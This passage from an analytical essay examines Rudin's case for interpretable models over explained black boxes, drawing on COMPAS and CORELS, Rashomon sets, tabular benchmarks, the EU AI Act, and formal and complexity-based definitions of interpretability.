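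2. When the stakes are high, explanations that do not match the model do harm.
3. For most high-stakes decisions, somebody can find an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

Organisations should therefore use the interpretable model and do without the explanation. This argument depends largely on Rudin's claim that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. If they did conflict, a hospital might accept flawed explanations to get better predictions.

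She uses "interpretable" more loosely than Doran and colleagues, usually to describe a model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to a person or consistent with what experts know, for example that risk never falls as a certain input rises. Her spectrum runs from such lightly constrained models to models that let people understand how all the variables work together. Only the latter clearly meet the 2017 definition.

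### A surrogate that agrees on 90 per cent of cases

Rudin's example is a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time, so it is wrong about one case in ten. The error rate can be much higher among refused applicants. Suppose the bank's forest refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants. A surrogate with the single rule "approve everyone" agrees with it on 9,000 of them but can't explain any of the refusals. A more sensible surrogate might disagree about 500 refusals and 500 approvals, so half of the refused applicants would get their reasons from a model that would have approved them.

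The bank could run both models on each applicant and hold back the letter whenever they disagree. But two models can agree for different reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history and ignores race. Because both inputs are correlated with race in her data, a surrogate could copy the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. The explanation given to a black defendant would then falsely attribute her predicted arrest to her race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

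Some explanations make a smaller claim and can be exactly right. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" concerns one change to one application, and the lender can check it by running the model. Rudin objects to these explanations because the lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for the applicant, who might find it easier to save money than to get a better-paid job. This makes the explanation less useful, but not incorrect.

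Rudin also infers that people who can't trust the explanations can't trust the black box. This does not follow, because a poor explanation of a model is not evidence that the model predicts badly.

Much of the harm Rudin describes comes from secrecy and the number of inputs rather than from false explanations. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff get each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure would be 3 per cent. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge has to take into account separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it if the company published the formula. Based on the documentation, she thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if it were public, so the example supports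 publishing models more than it supports replacing complicated ones.

### CORELS and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known evidence that simple models can be accurate is a comparison between COMPAS and CORELS, an algorithm whose name stands for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. Rudin prints a complete model that CORELS learned from Florida records:

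1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested its rule lists on ProPublica's data. Over ten rounds of training and testing, the lists averaged 66.5 per cent accuracy, against 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. Both figures varied by about two points between rounds, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

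The tie is weak evidence about black boxes in general. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, so the result is not evidence about forests or neural networks. CORELS also had the advantage of learning from the same dataset that supplied the test cases. The test counted every COMPAS score from 5 to 10 as a prediction of arrest, which discards the difference between a 5 and a 10. The tie does show that, on these data, a secret score with 130 inputs was no more accurate than a list that fits on an index card.

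Anyone can study the list and find its oddities. It predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, but not for a woman of 19 or 24 with the same record. It predicts arrest for a man with no record until he turns 21. A judge who finds these rules indefensible can object without seeing any data. However, the list is no fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black people than for white people.

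### Why many models fit equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the error of model f, and L* the lowest error in the class. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

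R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains an interpretable model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which one can prove that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists without first finding it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains the idea with polynomials. If every function within some distance of a complicated polynomial is accurate, the accurate functions include smoother ones. If the distance is large enough, some of them are polynomials of a lower degree. The argument requires a class of simple functions that includes some close to the complicated ones.

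*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise, or randomness in outcomes that the inputs can't predict, helps make Rashomon sets large. Suppose that a fifth of the bank's applicants each have between a 48 and a 52 per cent chance of repaying. Two models could make opposite predictions for all of them and the same predictions for everyone else, and their expected accuracy would differ by at most 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.8 percentage points. If the inputs fully determined who repays, each of these applicants would be an error for one model or the other, so at least one model would have an overall error rate of 10 per cent or more.

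Noise also leads analysts to choose a simpler class of models, because it makes overfitting easier. A larger fraction of that class then performs about as well as its best member. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proves that adding noise to the inputs raises this fraction for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Simple models can also be accurate when the data has little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well.

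A large Rashomon set can also be a problem. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different algorithms can produce additive models that are equally accurate but contradict each other. They also found that models with very few inputs can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. Rudin sees the choice between models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. A loan applicant may disagree if the chosen model refuses them and an equally accurate one would have approved them. Both models could be interpretable, so the definition wouldn't help the bank choose between them.

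### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is an input with a clear meaning. The broadest recent evidence is *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), which reviews 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but this advantage shrank over time. The review's search ended in November 2024, so it does not cover the newest networks.

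A study of heart attacks does include two newer networks. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten classifiers to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who hasn't. After they removed two inputs that mostly reflected an existing diagnosis, the results were:

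| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine (an additive model with some terms for pairs of inputs) | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (a pretrained neural network) | 0.8440 |

Removing the two inputs had lowered every model's performance by about 0.05, fifty times the gap between the additive model and the best network. But these results come from a single survey, and the models identified past heart attacks instead of predicting future ones.

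Leaderboards that cover many datasets are less favorable to interpretable models, at least linear ones. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best linear entry scored 919 and the leading neural network 1,569, so the network would beat it on about 42 datasets for every one it lost. In one table of *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report, the best linear entry scores slightly below a random forest with default settings. These ratings reflect how often a method wins, so a high rating can come from many small wins.

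Rudin would not expect linear models to do well. In 2025 she wrote that a straight line can't represent how the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. She claims that additive models and carefully optimised decision trees, small enough to fit on a sheet of paper, are accurate enough for most noisy problems. Accuracy does depend on the kind of interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a formula did best, and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 yes/no problems, most methods had similar scores.

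Additive models have a weakness when three or more inputs act together. In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) built a method that allows such interactions and compared it with the explainable boosting machine on 35 tasks. The new method had a lower error on 21 tasks and a higher error on two, and its average error was 29.1 per cent lower. However, they tuned their own method but ran the boosting machine with its default settings.

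Single inputs and pairs still accounted for a median of 99.2 per cent of the variation in their model's outputs. Even so small a remainder can matter when the outcome has little noise. If a model's squared error is only 1 per cent of the variation in the outcome, as it might be for an engineering measurement, dropping a component worth another 0.8 per cent nearly doubles the error. If the squared error is already 50 per cent, as it might be for loan defaults, dropping that component raises it only to 50.8 per cent.

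Lending has been one of Rudin's best examples. In 2018, FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model she helped build won a prize. Black boxes have improved since then. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, a pretrained network, beat CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Both models are opaque, so this doesn't show how far an additive model would fall behind, and the margins could be small. But a lender can no longer assume that a model that matches boosted trees also matches the best model.

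The claim about accuracy is well supported for noisy tabular data with a moderate number of meaningful inputs, as long as the interpretable model is more flexible than a weighted sum. It is less well supported for large datasets and for outcomes that the inputs determine almost completely.

### Images and language

The claim is weakest for images and language. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate both fields, and her account of noise explains why. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so two models that label many pictures differently can't both be accurate.

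She still thinks that image models can be partly interpretable. Her 2018 paper describes networks with an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network might compare the bird's throat and feathers with those of known sparrows, then calculate a weighted sum of the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A user can study the weighted sum, but a deep network still calculates the similarities. If nobody can follow that calculation, only the weighted sum meets Doran and colleagues' definition.

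Simple models can also have complex inputs. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as deep networks, and a doctor or loan officer may not understand those inputs.

Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, support Rudin's position for medicine but similarly concede that scores simple enough for a doctor to work out by hand may not be accurate on complex data. They look for more flexible interpretable models to use with genetic data and scans.

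### The pneumonia model

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Because the model was additive, they could see the effect of each input, and they found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Lipton explains that patients with asthma were in fact less likely to die, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, these patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

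Explanations of individual predictions might also have exposed the problem. If asthma changes an additive model's score by −0.5 and one patient in ten has it, its Shapley value for a patient with asthma is −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45, which correctly shows that asthma lowers the score. A doctor who read explanations for ten random patients would have a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one with asthma. She would also need software that listed asthma among the reasons, and she would have to realise that she was seeing a general pattern rather than one unusual patient. Rudin herself accepts that explanations can reveal such errors. She says that even an explained black box would have revealed that a neural network relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

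The advantage of the additive model is that its user can check all of it. If it has forty inputs and no terms for pairs of inputs, she can see every effect by looking at forty graphs. After reading a hundred explanations of a black box, she still can't rule out a similar mistake in the cases she hasn't read. Even with the graphs, she needs medical knowledge to recognize the mistake, in this case that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

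A problem found in an interpretable model isn't always easy to fix. At a single cut-off, the additive model of Bin Tareaf and colleagues detected 75.4 per cent of women's heart attacks and 89.0 per cent of men's. Over five runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs partly stood in for sex. Also adjusting the scores separately for men and women reduced it to 1.0 point. But using separate cut-offs for men and women reduced a black box's gap to about 1.1 points, so narrowing the gap did not require anyone to understand the model.

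### Performance without understanding

Lipton warns that the wish for transparency can conflict with more important goals. Transparent models might help to win doctors' trust now but hinder better health care later. He says people should give up predictive power only for a good reason, and not just because an institution is biased against new methods. A small loss of accuracy can affect many people. If a screening programme covers 100,000 people with a disease and the share it detects falls from 90 to 89 per cent, it misses another 1,000 people.

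He also asks what it means to trust a model. If trust only means confidence that the model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability adds nothing. Medicine often accepts this reasoning for drugs. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

The pneumonia model shows that this depends on how performance is measured. Testing it on other past patients' records would not have revealed the problem. Those with asthma had also received aggressive treatment, so the model's prediction that few of them would die would have been correct. To discover the problem through testing, the hospital would have had to run a trial in which it acted on the predictions, putting patients with asthma at risk. Success in such a trial is a strong reason to use a model that nobody understands, at least while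 conditions stay the same. Good results on old records are a much weaker reason, and reading the model is then an easy way to look for mistakes that don't show up in the records.

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, because the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of model varies so much between datasets that a hospital can't judge it without figures for its own problem. If the black box turned out to be more accurate, the hospital could still decide whether the extra accuracy justified giving up interpretability.

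### What the EU AI Act requires

Rudin complained in 2018 that European data protection law did not make clear whether an explanation of an automated decision had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two articles on the subject. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", where deployers are the organisations that use the systems. The systems must also come with instructions that cover matters such as their accuracy and known risks. A 2026 amendment delayed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*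 (The National Law Review, 2026).

Under Article 86, someone who believes a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

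Billa and colleagues cite the Act as one reason for the growing demand for interpretable models, but neither article explicitly requires them. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, whereas Doran and colleagues' definition requires that a user be able to understand the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. A bank could probably comply with the wording of Article 13 while using a large random forest, if its staff had enough information to use the scores properly.

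Article 86, unlike the definition, requires a bank to give reasons when an applicant with a right to an explanation asks for them. A bank that gave none would violate Article 86 even if its model was the three-weight loan formula. A bank using a forest that nobody can follow could still comply by giving an honest account of the forest's role and the main elements of the decision.

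## Competing definitions, informal and mathematical

Researchers and standards bodies have also defined interpretability in other ways, most of them easier to satisfy than the 2017 definition.

### Informal rivals

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, discuss three influential definitions. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Biran and Cotton (2017) call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations. Miller (2019) measures interpretability by how well an observer can understand what caused a decision. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, start from Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".

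In *What is Interpretability?*, the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher treat interpretation as an activity in which a person takes an explanation that is hard to understand and produces an easier one from it. The American standards agency NIST, in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, uses "explainability" for an account of a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of the system's outputs in light of its purpose. This sense of interpretability is close to the one in Article 13 of the EU AI Act.

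| Definition | What it asks for | What it admits that the 2017 definition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Khanna and Koyejo | The user can predict the output | A network that recognises cats, whose output a child can predict |
| Biran and Cotton | A human can understand the operations | A secret system that its vendor has described accurately |
| Miller | An observer can understand the cause of a decision | A huge forest, if she knows what decided one case |
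| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Someone can present the system in understandable terms | A black box with a good summary |
| Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher | Someone can turn an explanation into a clearer one | A network with a readable surrogate |
| NIST | The output has a clear meaning for the system's purpose | A secret credit score, with a key that gives the risk of default for each value |

A child can predict the cat network's output by looking at the photograph, without knowing anything about the network. A person can therefore predict a model's output without understanding how the model produces it. How well people predict the outputs of models they can see in full is a separate, experimental question.

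Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define the terms differently. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability is the ability to connect the result to existing knowledge of the subject. A physicist who can describe the patterns that a layer of an image network responds to, but can't relate them to any physical quantity, has interpreted the layer without explaining it. Under these definitions, explaining a model requires interpreting some of it, because otherwise there would be nothing to connect to the physics.

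Doran and colleagues' classes have no such order, since a forest that nobody can follow counts as comprehensible if it comes with a letter of reasons. The disagreement is partly about how much counts as interpretation. Gambhir and colleagues count a network that imitates a slow simulation as having some interpretability, because physicists can vary the noise in its inputs and check its behaviour in extreme cases, even though its workings stay opaque. Under the 2017 definition, watching outputs does not count as studying the calculation. The physicists' order has the advantage of ruling out a letter that a second model has copied from old refusal letters, because such a letter does not connect any part of the forest to anything else.

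Gambhir and colleagues also separate interpretability from knowledge of the subject, and compare interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description. They write that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its real value or is 1. By that standard, the loan formula would be just as interpretable without its labels, though a person could learn less from it.

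A short description doesn't guarantee that a user can understand a model either. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a string of, for example, 256 zeros and ones, and a page or two of code describes it completely. Suppose a bank put each applicant's answers to 200 yes/no questions through such a function and approved anyone whose string began with 128 zeros. A clerk with a laptop could apply the rule to any applicant instantly. There are probably about 2⁷² sets of answers that the bank would approve, but no known method could find even one of them in a realistic amount of time.

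### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed measuring interpretability by the difficulty of such questions. They consider models with *n* yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, and ask three main questions about an applicant:

- **Smallest change:** how few inputs would have to flip to reverse the decision?
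- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of her answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the other answers are?
- **Counting completions:** if only some of the answers are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

Suppose the bank asks five yes/no questions, counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and approves anyone who scores 5 or more on

score = 5 × job + 4 × guarantor + 2 × savings + 1 × long address − 3 × past default.

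An applicant has a job, a guarantor and a long-standing address, but no savings and no past default. She scores 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the bank approves her. To find the smallest change that would reverse the decision, Barceló and colleagues rank the inputs by how far flipping each one would lower the score. The score would drop by 5 for the job, 4 for the guarantor, 3 for the default and 1 for the address, while gaining savings would raise it. Losing the job leaves her on 5, still approved. Losing the guarantor as well leaves her on 1, which gets her rejected. The smallest change is two inputs, and no smaller one would work because the method always takes the largest drops available.

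The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. A job alone doesn't guarantee approval, since an applicant with a job, a past default and nothing else scores 2. A job and a guarantor are enough together, because the score is at least 6 even with a default. A job and no past default would also be enough, with a score of at least 5, so an applicant can have several smallest sufficient reasons.

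Counting has no such shortcut. For someone with a job, 13 of the 16 possible sets of remaining answers lead to approval, compared with only 3 for someone without one. The analyst can list the combinations when there are five questions, but thirty questions would produce about half a billion combinations for each answer to the job question.

The ranking depends on how the work grows with the size of the model. A problem is "fast" in the table below if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The coNP-complete problems are the reverse case, in which a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ contains still harder problems, which would remain hard even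 for a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly. The #P-complete problems require counting the solutions, which is harder still.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
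| Counting completions | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

Under this proposal, one class of models is strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question falls into an easier category for the first class. Trees are more interpretable than networks on every question, and linear models are more interpretable than networks on every question except counting. Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees.

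Questions about neural networks can be hard to answer because networks can reproduce any logical circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero can compute "not *x*" as max(0, 1 − *x*). It can compute "*x*, *y* and *z*" as max(0, *x* + *y* + *z* − 2), which is 1 only when all three are 1. A method that always answered questions about networks quickly would therefore also quickly answer the same questions about every circuit, including questions that computer scientists already know to be hard.

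Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that deep networks are less interpretable than shallow ones. The questions are already hard for networks with a few layers, so the categories in the table can't show a difference, and they used a finer scale. Under an unproven assumption about that scale, they showed that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 9*t* + 27 layers than in networks with 3*t* + 3, for every positive whole number *t* (36 layers compared with 6 when *t* = 1). The result covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units.

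The hardness of counting for linear models also depends on how many digits the weights have. If thirty weights are whole numbers between −9 and 9, the score can take at most 271 values. A computer can go through the inputs one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each value, which takes a few thousand additions. The #P entry in the table is therefore not a practical obstacle for a bank with weights such as 5, 4 and −3. The count becomes hard only when the weights have so many digits that almost every combination has a different total. Even then, a fast method can approximate the count as closely as desired for a linear model, though not for networks in general.

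### One applicant or all of them

These questions concern one applicant at a time, whereas the 2017 definition concerns the whole mapping. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the approach to questions about every possible input. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the decision for everybody. If flipping question 7 alone would reverse the decision for even one possible applicant, the set has to include question 7. If it never would, the set can omit it. There is thus exactly one smallest global set, while a single decision can have exponentially many smallest sufficient reasons. That difference has a surprising effect on the difficulty of finding them:

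| Model | Smallest sufficient reason for one case | Smallest sufficient reason for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and networks, the global question is easier than the local one. For linear models it is harder, because an input can have a weight and still never matter. Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores 8 or more on

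4 × job + 4 × guarantor + 1 × long address.

The first two terms add up to 0, 4 or 8, so the extra point for the address never changes the decision. An input can therefore have no effect on any decision even if its weight isn't zero, although a weight of zero guarantees that it has none. To find out whether an input with a nonzero weight ever matters, the analyst has to determine whether some combination of the other weights falls just short of the cut-off. This is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard when there are many weights with many digits.

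Bassan and colleagues take this as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, which seems too strong. The weight still gives the exact effect of the address on every applicant's score, and the difficulty arises only when the cut-off turns scores into decisions. The tally method also solves this puzzle when the weights are short whole numbers.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the method to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. They added the Shapley value of an input to the list of questions and found that all of them are hard for ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear models. Making the individual models small doesn't help in general, because the difficulty comes from combining them.

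Two linear models are enough to make some of the questions hard. Suppose the bank approves only applicants whom two formulas both accept. The formulas use the same weights, but one accepts totals of 1,000 or more and the other accepts totals of 1,000 or less, so an applicant needs exactly 1,000. Whether anyone could get a loan depends on whether some of the weights add up to exactly 1,000, which is the subset-sum problem again.

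The questions are easier to answer for trees. For a fixed number of trees, all of them have fast methods except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. The work grows roughly as *mᵏ* for *k* trees with *m* leaves each. The forest of 100 trees that Jo and colleagues grew on the Adult data averaged about 1,370 leaves per tree. Three such trees would give 2.6 billion combinations of leaves, which a computer can search. A hundred would give more than 10³⁰⁰, so methods that are fast for a fixed number of trees don't help with a forest of ordinary size.

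### Easy for a computer, hard for a person

Bassan and colleagues conclude that, where interpretability matters, a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones. This is sensible advice for someone writing software to generate explanations, but the reverse can be true for someone who wants to read the model. A forest of 10,000 trees with one test each is an additive model that can be drawn as one graph per input, while nobody can take in a single tree with a million leaves.

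The billion-row table shows the problem. A computer can find the smallest change by searching the rows, count completions by adding up the approvals, and find the smallest sufficient reason by trying every set of input questions against every row. None of these tasks takes longer than roughly the square of the number of rows, so they all count as fast. By this measure, lookup tables are more interpretable than decision trees, for which one of these tasks is hard, and linear models, for which a different one is hard. The table does well because the measure compares the work with the size of the model, and the table is enormous.

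The same thing happens with ordinary trees. Bassan and colleagues find out which inputs ever matter in a tree by comparing its leaves in pairs. The single tree that Jo and colleagues grew on the Adult data had about 2,551 leaves, which makes 3.25 million pairs. A laptop can compare them almost instantly, but a person comparing one pair per second would need 38 days of nonstop work.

Complexity results also concern the hardest cases in a class of systems as the systems grow without limit, while the 2017 definition concerns one system and one user. Questions about a particular five-unit network may be trivial to answer even though they are hard for networks in general. Giving the inputs meaningless names can make a system harder for a user to understand, but it does not change the complexity results.

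Barceló and colleagues anticipated much of this. They describe most existing definitions as subjective and dependent on people, and they present their results as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs, without claiming to have found the right notion of interpretability. They also note that the ranking depends on which questions one picks, as the comparison of trees and linear models shows.

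If a question about a model is computationally hard, that is evidence against interpretability, at least for the worst models in a class. A question that no computer can answer is presumably also beyond a person with a computer, so she can't have the kind of understanding that consists in answering it. A fast method for answering the question is much weaker evidence in favour of interpretability, because a person may get the answer from a program and learn nothing else about how the model maps inputs to outputs.

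### When the model and the user reach the same answer

Barbiero and colleagues put the user into the mathematics. Let *m* be the function that the model computes, *h* the user's own way of getting from inputs to answers, and τ a translation from the model's terms into hers. The model is interpretable to her if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

On the left, the model computes an output and somebody translates it. On the right, somebody translates the input and the user works out the answer herself. The paper calls the condition inference equivariance, and illustrates it with a model that judges whether the number in a picture is even:

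| Picture | x₁, translated as "one" | x₂, translated as "red" | m(x), translated as "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A one in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the zero that isn't red, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates as "even". The user is told that the number is neither a one nor red, and works out that it is zero and therefore even. The model and the user reach the same answer, as they do in the other two rows.

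The table leaves out the fourth possible input, (1, 1), which is the number one in red. A model that uses only x₁ would return 0 for it, and the user would agree. But the three rows fit equally well with a model that returns 1 for anything red, and that model would classify a red number one as even. The user can't tell which of these models she has from agreement on the three rows alone.

To establish the condition by testing, the user would have to check every possible input, and the number of possible inputs doubles with each binary feature added. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Random testing gives weaker assurance. If the user and the model agree on 3,000 random pictures, she can be about 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than one in a thousand of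 all possible pictures. That could still leave 10²⁷ pictures on which they disagree, possibly including the ones she cares about.

The paper proposes inserting a small set of concepts between the pixels and the output, chosen so that the pixels add no information about the output once the concepts are known. With ten yes/no concepts, a user has only 1,024 combinations to check. But this covers only the step from concepts to output. A network may still turn the pixels into concepts in a way that nobody can follow, so the mapping from the actual inputs stays opaque under the 2017 definition.

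The translation can also go wrong. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose internal labels are the Latin words for "zero" and "one", but swapped, so that "unum" marks the zeros. A translation that swaps them back satisfies the condition, but a user who trusted the labels would get the two concepts backwards.

### Whether agreement amounts to understanding

In the example, the user works out whether the number is even rather than predicting what the model will say. If *h* is always her own answer to the problem, the condition tests whether she agrees with the model, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. A loan analyst may know exactly what the −3 does and believe that it should be −1. She would often decide differently from the formula, so it would fail the condition even though she understands it. An impenetrable network that never made a mistake about even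 numbers would pass, because everyone who can tell odd from even would agree with it.

The other reading is that *h* is her prediction of the model's output. This is Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition with a translation added, as Barbiero and colleagues more or less acknowledge when they say that their condition formally captures it. The analyst now meets the condition because she can predict the formula's output, and so does the child who predicts the cat network's output.

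A person whose answers always match a system's may still not know how the system produces them. Suppose a calculator multiplies in binary, and a person multiplies in decimal with pencil and paper. They get the same product every time (within the calculator's range), and the translation between the two notations is exact. If the person doesn't know how the calculator multiplies, she understands the function but not the calculation, and the 2017 definition requires both.

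A person who has mastered a system's function may not need to study its calculation. Someone who knows that the calculator multiplies can answer any general question about its results, and a user of an additive model can plot a curve without studying the small network that produces it. But the user has to know that the system matches her description on every input, and she can't establish this by testing when the inputs are numerous. Usually somebody has to examine how the system computes its outputs. If the analyst knows that the bank's model is a weighted sum of three inputs plus a constant, she can work out the whole formula from the scores of four suitably chosen applicants, but without that knowledge even four million scores would not be enough to determine it.

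Pan and Zhang separate agreement on results from agreement on steps. In their definition for black boxes, one system understands another on an input *x* if their outputs differ by less than a small number δ. When the intermediate results are visible, each of the model's intermediate results, x₁, x₂ and so on, must also lie within δ of a result that the person reaches, in the same order. The person may have further steps that the model lacks. The calculator fails this stricter test because its binary intermediate results have no counterpart in the person's working.

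The stricter test fits the word "how" in the 2017 definition more closely, but it is the wrong test, because understanding a procedure means being able to follow it, whether or not one would have used it. An engineer can understand binary multiplication without ever multiplying that way herself, and a bank manager who judges applicants by talking to them can still follow the loan formula.

Pan and Zhang also didn't manage to apply the test directly, because nobody can write down every process by which people might recognise something. A handwritten 4, for example, can be recognised as an angle crossed by a stroke, as a stroke joined to a plus sign, or at a glance. So they trained a network layer by layer and asked a user which units responded to something meaningful. They froze those units and retrained the rest, repeating this until the user had accepted every unit in the layer or found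 no new ones to accept. This gives each part a name, but the name may not describe everything the unit responds to, and the user may not be able to say what thousands of named parts do together.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

A year later, an overlapping group of researchers replaced the single condition with a two-step procedure. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who wants an interpretable model should first describe the user and then derive mathematical conditions from that description, so a different user would lead to different conditions. This approach at least removes the vagueness of "a user" in the 2017 definition.

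Their own example is a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to think. A model is interpretable to her under three conditions:

1. **The model uses her concepts in her sense.** Whenever a change makes an object larger in her judgement, the model's number for "size" must also rise.
2. **The output depends only on those concepts.** If a change to the input *z* leaves every concept as it was, the output must stay the same: f(z′) = f(z) whenever c(z′) = c(z).
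3. **The model combines the concepts in a way she can reason about.** She chooses a family of functions, such as linear ones, and the model must belong to it.

The paper expresses the last condition through a property that every function in the family shares. A linear function of one concept, for example, always equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] = f(c).

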